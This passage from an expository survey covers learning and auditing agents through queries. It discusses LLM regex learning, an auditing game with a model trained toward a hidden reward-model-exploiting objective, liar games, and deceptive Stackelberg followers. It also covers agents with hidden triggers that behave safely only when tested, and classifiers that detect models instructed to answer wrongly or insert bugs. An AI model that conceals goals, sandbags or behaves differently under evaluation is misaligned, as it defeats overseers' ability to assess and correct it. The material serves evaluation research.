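A counterexample gives the language model a reason to propose a new candidate. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, (ab)\* matches any number of repetitions of "ab". Repetitions can be nested, as in ((ab)\*c)\*, and deeper nesting makes a pattern harder to find.

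The set-up resembles Angluin's game without membership queries, with the language model as the learner and a program as the teacher. In the fullest version, the language model also analyzes why its last proposal failed, and corrects any proposal that is invalid or conflicts with earlier counterexamples. The table shows how often the model found a correct expression over an alphabet of three symbols.

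| Depth of nesting | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples with reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

The form of the counterexamples also mattered. The teacher can say that the proposal is wrong about every string made of S, a digit and #run, instead of listing strings such as S2#run and S8#run separately. In the full version, grouping strings like this raised success from 47.6% to 85.7% at depth 2. Having the language model propose ten expressions at once and keeping the best did not help.

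These results are from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, did much better at depth 4, the hardest level, where it succeeded on 85.7% of the patterns with its highest reasoning setting and the full method. It also depended less on the feedback. At depth 3, it found 75.0% of the patterns from random examples, and the full method raised this to 85.7%.

A conventional algorithm would still be more reliable on this task if it could ask membership queries too. The patterns correspond to machines with three to nine states, and Wissmann's bound implies that L# needs at most 411 queries to identify any nine-state machine with three inputs, if the counterexamples have at most 32 symbols. But a language model can apply the same approach to problems for which nobody has written a special algorithm. However, most agents lack a perfect teacher. Liu and colleagues could build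 one only because a program can check whether two regular expressions are equivalent.

### Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

A language model can also be the agent being questioned. In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and other groups try to discover it. Because the first group knows the objective, it can check the others' conclusions.

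Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training documents described invented errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The language model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

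Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using a mixture of questioning, searches of the training data and analysis of the network's internal signals. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

A team that sees only replies might notice chocolate in an odd recipe, but many explanations fit that observation, including a liking for chocolate. To design a query that distinguishes between them, the team first has to think of reward models as a possible explanation. The same difficulty arose in program induction, where the right candidate was often missing. Someone who can search the training documents may find the explanation written down.

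The game is limited evidence about how much access matters, because only one team worked without it and the teams may have differed in skill. The training documents also described the errors explicitly, so searching them was unusually productive. An objective that emerged by accident might not be described in the training data at all. Black-box questioning is also less reliable if the language model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

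## Agents whose answers mislead

Methods that eliminate candidate models assume that every response is truthful. Without that assumption, how much harder it is to identify the model depends on what limits the agent's lies. If the agent can lie only once, a few extra queries are enough to correct for it. If it consistently acts like a different agent, no number of queries will expose it, though the questioner can sometimes ensure that it gains nothing by pretending. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results may reveal nothing about its behaviour in ordinary use.

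### A limited number of lies

The mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game with wrong answers in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam proposed a similar one in his autobiography in 1976. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other must find it by asking yes/no questions. With honest answers, 20 questions are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Ulam asked how many the second player would need if the first could lie once or twice. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the many variants, now known as Rényi-Ulam games.

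For one lie, the answer is 25. The lower limit comes from a counting argument by Elwyn Berlekamp, which *The entropy of lies* (2018) likens to the sphere-packing bound in coding theory. With *q* questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. No sequence may fit two numbers, so *n* numbers require

n × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q

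For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side is 33.6 million. The questioner needs the five extra questions because they also have to work out whether and when the other player lied. The same count gives a minimum of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

The number of extra questions needed to handle misleading answers grows slowly with the number of candidate models. In the toy case of two actions and five facts, allowing for one lie raises the minimum from 29 yes/no questions to 34. For Logistics, the minimum rises from 304 to 312. These figures assume that the questioner can ask about any group of candidate models, which real queries seldom allow.

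Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a strategy that achieves 25. The questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number, the favourite, then fits all the answers. Another 20 numbers differ from it in one digit, and each is right if the answer about that digit was the lie. Five questions remain:

| Questions left | The questioner asks whether the number is | After a yes | After a no |
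|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the favourite or one of 11 others | favourite and 11 others | 10 numbers |
| 4 | the favourite or one of 4 others | favourite and 4 others | 8 numbers |
| 3 | the favourite or one particular other | favourite and 1 other | 4 numbers |
| 2 | the favourite | favourite only | 2 numbers |

A "no" contradicts the favourite, so every number still possible conflicts with one answer. The other player has therefore used up the lie, and ordinary halving finds the number in the remaining questions. A simpler method is to ask each of the 20 questions twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, but this can take 41 questions.

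A questioner who expects honesty can check for it with one extra question. After the first 20 answers, they ask whether the number is the favourite. A "yes" confirms that it is, because a player who had already lied could not lie again and would have to say no. The questioner therefore needs only 21 questions against an honest player. After a "no", 21 numbers remain and the total rises to 26, one more than with the best strategy.

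If the questioner has to send all the questions at once, every two candidates must differ in at least three answers if the agent may lie once, or at least 2e + 1 answers if it may lie *e* times. Golovin and colleagues' method of grouping copies of each model requires the same condition. Pelc explains that choosing the questions is then equivalent to designing an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver restore a message after noise has changed some of its bits.

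#### Lies that grow with the number of questions

An agent that errs at random with probability *p* produces more false answers the longer the questioning lasts. According to a result of Rényi's that *The entropy of lies* reports, finding one of *N* candidates then takes about

log₂ N / (1 − h(p))

questions, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability *p*. The formula is accurate only for large *N*, but it shows how the cost rises for one number in a million:

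| Share of false answers | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 1% | 22 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 25% | 106 |
| 40% | 686 |
| 49% | 69,000 |

If an agent lies at random on half of all yes-or-no questions, its answers contain no information. An agent that always lies is as useful as an honest one, as long as the questioner knows that it always lies.

An agent that chooses which answers to falsify does more damage than one that makes random errors. Suppose three candidates remain and the agent may lie in up to a third of its answers. A yes/no question can separate at most one candidate from the other two, so the agent can always give an answer that contradicts at most one of the three. By spreading out the contradictions, it can ensure that at least two candidates have no more than a third of the answers against them. The questioner can't decide between those two, however many questions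 they ask. If the errors were random and occurred at the same rate, the questioner could still find one number in a million with about 240 questions.

Repeating a question helps only if the agent's errors vary. A robot that wrongly believes a door is locked will give the same false answer every time. If the questioner assumes the robot will give at most one false answer in total, asking about the door twice violates that assumption.

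### An agent with a stake in the result

An agent that cares what the questioner will do with its answers has a reason to coordinate its lies. Game theorists study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the response it likes best. A leader who doesn't know the follower's preferences can use strategies as queries and learn from the responses. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that these learning methods assume truthful responses, even though followers can gain by misleading the leader.

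In the main example, a ranger agency can patrol one of two areas each day, and a poacher raids one of them. The poacher loses 1 if caught. The value of a successful raid depends on black-market prices, which the agency doesn't know.

| Successful raid on | Value to poacher A | Value to poacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The agency loses 1 from a successful raid, and gains 1 from catching the poacher in area 1 or 0.99 from catching the poacher in area 2. If it patrols area 1 on 60% of days, poacher A prefers to raid area 1 and poacher B prefers to raid area 2. This patrol is therefore a distinguishing query if the poacher responds honestly.

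Against poacher A, the agency does best by patrolling area 1 on 75% of days. The poacher then gains nothing on average, and the agency gains 0.5. Against poacher B, the agency does best by patrolling each area on half of the days, and both sides gain nothing on average. But suppose poacher A raids area 2 during the learning phase, as B would. The agency concludes that it is dealing with B and patrols each area on half of the days. Poacher A then raids area 1 and gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average.

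Adaptive queries don't help, because poacher B is one of the candidates and the pretender's responses all fit that model. A policy can't tell the pretender from a real poacher B, just as it couldn't tell the map robot from the table robot. Further queries only make the agency more confident in the wrong model. The counting methods for one or two lies don't help either, because the pretender answers every distinguishing query falsely.

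#### Making honesty pay

Gan and colleagues propose changing how the leader uses the answers. The agency announces in advance how it will patrol for each type of poacher, and chooses these patrols so that no poacher gains by pretending to be another type. It keeps the 75% patrol for poacher A. For poacher B, it patrols area 1 just over half the time, which makes a real poacher B raid area 2. If poacher A pretends to be B, it has to raid area 2 as well and loses a third of a point on average, so it does better by being honest.

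Under this policy, the agency loses 0.005 against poacher B, but it gains 0.2475 on average instead of zero if both types are equally likely. The remedy works only if the pretender has to keep pretending after the patrols are fixed. A poacher who could stop then would raid area 1 and still gain almost 1.

Sometimes a leader does best by ignoring the follower's answers. In one game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a leader who believes the follower gets almost nothing, while one who commits to the same strategy for both types of follower gets 0.5 on average. Deception can also benefit both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

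Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation of the best policy unless P = NP. But the leader can compute the best policy efficiently if it may choose at random among several strategies for each type and requires that honesty be the follower's best option.

The poacher can imitate only one other type. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower invent any preferences. They show that in various settings the follower can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. A larger set of candidate models therefore gives a strategic agent more models to imitate.

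#### Consistency checks

A questioner can still catch an agent whose false answers are inconsistent. In a deterministic environment, a robot that falsely reports that it can't load a package must, to stay consistent, also report failure for every plan that includes loading. A questioner who asks about the steps and the whole plan at different times may find a contradiction, which shows that at least one answer was false but not which one.

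Exam answers can be checked for consistency in a similar way. Gan and colleagues mention test-takers who hide their strength to get a more favourable exam. A strong candidate who deliberately gets a random half of the questions wrong will miss about half of the easiest ones, which a truly average candidate would nearly always get right. But a candidate who knows how difficult each question is can miss only the hard ones. Consistency checks therefore make pretending harder, but an agent can still pass them if it can work out what the agent it is imitating would do.

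### An agent that recognises tests

An agent can also act honestly in every test and differently afterwards. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, argues that no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk from such an agent. The author of this preprint is Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University, not the Srivastava who worked with Verma. The argument has four premises:

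1. The agent has a hidden switch. On some inputs, called triggers, it behaves unsafely.
2. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs, but at least a larger share δ of the inputs in actual use.
3. On all other inputs, the unsafe agent responds exactly as a safe one would.
4. The evaluator sees only the agent's responses and has no access to inputs from actual use.

Suppose the evaluator draws *m* random test inputs. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of them is a trigger, and the evaluator gets the same evidence from a safe agent as from an unsafe one. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the risk, its average error for at least one of the two agents is at least

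(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose one in 1,000 test inputs is a trigger, half of the real inputs are triggers, and L is 1. The error after 100 tests is then at least 11 percentage points, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger.

An agent can mislead without intending to deceive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers have rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region uses it in snow on almost every trip.

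#### Does adaptivity help?

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who, instead of testing at random, chooses each query after seeing the earlier responses. Here a random procedure places the triggers so that each input has probability ε of being one. The chance that *m* queries include a trigger is then at most mε, however the evaluator chooses them. Until a query hits a trigger, every response is the safe one and gives no hint of where the triggers are. Moore's combination lock defeats adaptive questioning for the same reason.

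But the guaranteed error is now much smaller:

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.02 percentage points, 500 times less than for random tests. Triggers scattered evenly over all inputs are as rare in actual use as in testing, so the agent poses little risk on average. An evaluator who ran no tests and declared every such agent safe would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The theorem therefore shows that adaptivity doesn't help find scattered triggers, but it doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator would miss a large risk. Srivastava acknowledges this difference between the two bounds.

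The proof also requires that actual use involve far more inputs than the evaluator can try, although the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If users only ever made one request, the evaluator could test that request and know the risk exactly.

Srivastava adds a secret so that the risk is large even when queries are adaptive. The agent's environment marks every real input in a way that the agent can check but the evaluator can't reproduce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every real input is then a trigger, but an evaluator with realistic computing power has almost no chance of constructing one.

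#### Testing the premises

This last result is much narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the secret requires whoever runs the environment to cooperate with the agent's hidden behaviour. An agent that recognises tests without this help has to rely on features of the inputs, such as an artificial-looking task, and an evaluator can try to remove those features. Srivastava also notes that the result fails if the evaluator can compute the check the agent uses.

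The fourth premise matters most. If the evaluator could obtain inputs from actual use, each would be a trigger with probability δ. When δ is one half, five inputs have a 97% chance of including at least one trigger. Even in the version with the secret, one recorded input from actual use would set off the unsafe behaviour.

The second premise is plausible for the car, but the car's triggers all involve snow, so they are not scattered at random. An evaluator who sees one failure in snow can test more snowy roads, and one who knows the car's market can start with them. Adaptive queries can exploit such patterns, which the theorem excludes by design.

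The third premise is the hardest to check, because any trace of the hidden behaviour on ordinary inputs would give the evaluator something to find. Srivastava's attempt to relax this premise contains an error. The formula for adaptive evaluators gives a bound of zero in the case where Srivastava says it matches the original theorem.

The paper contains no experiments, and Srivastava cautions that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Srivastava concludes that black-box tests alone can't guarantee safety in the worst case, and that developers should add other safeguards, such as examining the agent's internals and monitoring it in use.

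One of the paper's results is meant to show the value of examining an agent's internal state, but it doesn't show that this access is what solves the problem. An evaluator with a probe that reads the internal state and correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs would need about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 5 points with 95% confidence. This evaluator also receives inputs from actual use, and anyone who could run the agent on such inputs and score the results would need only about 740 samples.

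### What a finite set of tests can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows more precisely which guarantees are possible and which are not. It treats average performance and perfect performance as separate goals, and the answers for the two are very different.

#### Average performance

Suppose a car maker wants to know how often its car fails in two regions, one with snow on 10% of trips and the other with snow on 90%. It can run one set of tests, half of them in snow, and weight the results differently for each region. For the first region, each snowy test gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each dry test a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the car fails 20% of the snowy tests and 1% of the dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 2.9% in the first region and 18.1% in the second.

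The cost depends on how much the environments overlap. Let *p* be the distribution of inputs in one environment and *q* the distribution of the tests. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch by

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

where the sum runs over all inputs *z*. They call the smallest mismatch that a single set of tests can achieve for the worst-matched environment the χ²-radius, V. To estimate the failure rates in *m* environments to within a margin *d*, with a total risk of error of at most η, it is enough to run on the order of

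(1 + V) × log(m/η) / d²

tests. In the example, V is 0.64, so the overlap factor is only 1.64. If the environments have nothing in common, the cost grows in proportion to *m*, because each environment needs its own tests.

This guarantee holds however the agent works inside, so it also covers an agent with a hidden switch. But it requires the tests to cover every input that can occur in use. If an agent can always tell a test from real use, the two sets of inputs don't overlap, so V is infinite and there is no guarantee.

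#### Perfect performance

A claim that an agent never fails, or fails on only a few inputs, is much harder to certify. Suppose a program adds two numbers, each below 2^20, which gives 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs. Either the program is always right, or it fails on one block of 274,877 consecutive inputs somewhere in the list. A million queries have at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. Until one does, every answer is correct, so an evaluator gains nothing by using earlier answers to choose the next query.

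Wu and colleagues prove in general that if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

no evaluator with *T* queries can reliably estimate the number of failures to within *M*, where *n* is the length of the input in bits. Here the evaluator can't estimate the number to within 137,438. Knowing that the agent is simple doesn't help, because a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block.

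The undetected failures affect only one input in four million, so they hardly change the average. Srivastava reaches an alarming conclusion by assuming that such rare inputs become common in actual use. Wu and colleagues don't need that assumption, but their theorem is about the number of failures, not the harm to users.

More structure can make certification possible. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. The STRIPS form helps in a similar way when questioning a planning agent, because it assumes that an action follows the same rule in every state. An agent that switches its behaviour during a test violates this assumption unless the user's vocabulary has a term for being tested.

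### Follow-up questions

An altered agent's answers, even if false, may differ from an unaltered agent's in ways that a program can learn to recognise. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) tests this on language models. After a model has answered a question, a program asks it roughly 50 fixed yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?", and records the probability that the model assigns to "yes" for each one. A simple classifier then uses a weighted sum of these probabilities to classify the model as altered or unaltered.

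In the experiment, some copies of a model received hidden instructions to answer questions incorrectly or to put bugs into the code they wrote. The table shows how often classifiers distinguished these copies from clean ones, depending on what information the classifiers received.

| Task | Language model | One question about confidence | Probabilities of likely next words | Follow-up questions |
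|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Yes/no questions | GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Writing code | GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.2% | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Writing code | GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 88.5% | 100% |

The classifier can work even when the model's replies are false. An altered model may reply that its answer is correct, but the classifier can still recognise it if its probability of saying "yes" differs from the clean model's. To escape detection, the altered model would have to match the clean one on many questions. A single question about confidence was almost useless in some cases. On the yes/no questions, however, the classifier reached most of its accuracy without the follow-up questions.

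The same method can tell language models of different sizes apart, often almost perfectly. A customer could use it to check whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model for the one they paid for. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the customer can ask each question several times and count the yeses. Counting worked nearly as well as using probabilities in a test of predicting whether answers were correct, but asking 50 questions ten times each would take 500 queries.

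The results are less informative about an agent that hides its behaviour. The altered models misbehaved during the test, so an evaluator with an answer key could have caught them by checking their answers to the yes/no questions. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of altered and clean copies. For the yes/no questions, these came from three harmful and three helpful sets of instructions. The classifier might miss an alteration unlike any of its examples, just as a fingerprint for known TLS versions can misidentify a new one.

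Sam and colleagues changed the models through instructions rather than training, and both models are now several generations old. Above all, the experiment doesn't test Srivastava's third premise. An agent that behaves exactly like a clean one until it meets a trigger gives the same replies as the clean one to every follow-up question. The method could expose such an agent only if the hidden behaviour affected its other replies, which the experiment didn't test.

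### Queries that resemble ordinary use

An agent that can't tell test inputs from real ones has no basis for behaving differently in tests. An evaluator can measure how much the two kinds of input differ by τ, the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Srivastava notes that replacing real inputs with similar test inputs changes the estimated risk by at most τL.

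The same number limits how well any agent can recognise tests. If tests and real inputs are equally common, the best possible detector is right with probability

(1 + τ)/2

At τ = 0.05, this is 52.5%, barely better than chance, and the estimated risk is off by at most 5 percentage points. If an agent correctly sorts 80% of the inputs into tests and real use, τ must be at least 0.6, and the guarantee allows an error of 60 points or more. When the recognition rate is high, good test results no longer rule out that the agent behaves differently in tests, though the high rate doesn't prove that it does.

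Using only realistic queries makes it harder to tell candidate models apart, because the queries that distinguish them best are often unusual. The interrogation algorithm puts a robot into states that rarely occur in its work, such as a package waiting where there is no truck, and methods for random outcomes repeat the same task many times. An agent could infer from either pattern that someone is testing it.

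One compromise is to collect requests from actual use, choose the most informative ones, and spread repetitions out among other tasks. The questioner will probably need more queries than if they could choose starting states freely. They also can't test situations missing from the collected requests, so a rule that matters only in an emergency may remain unknown.
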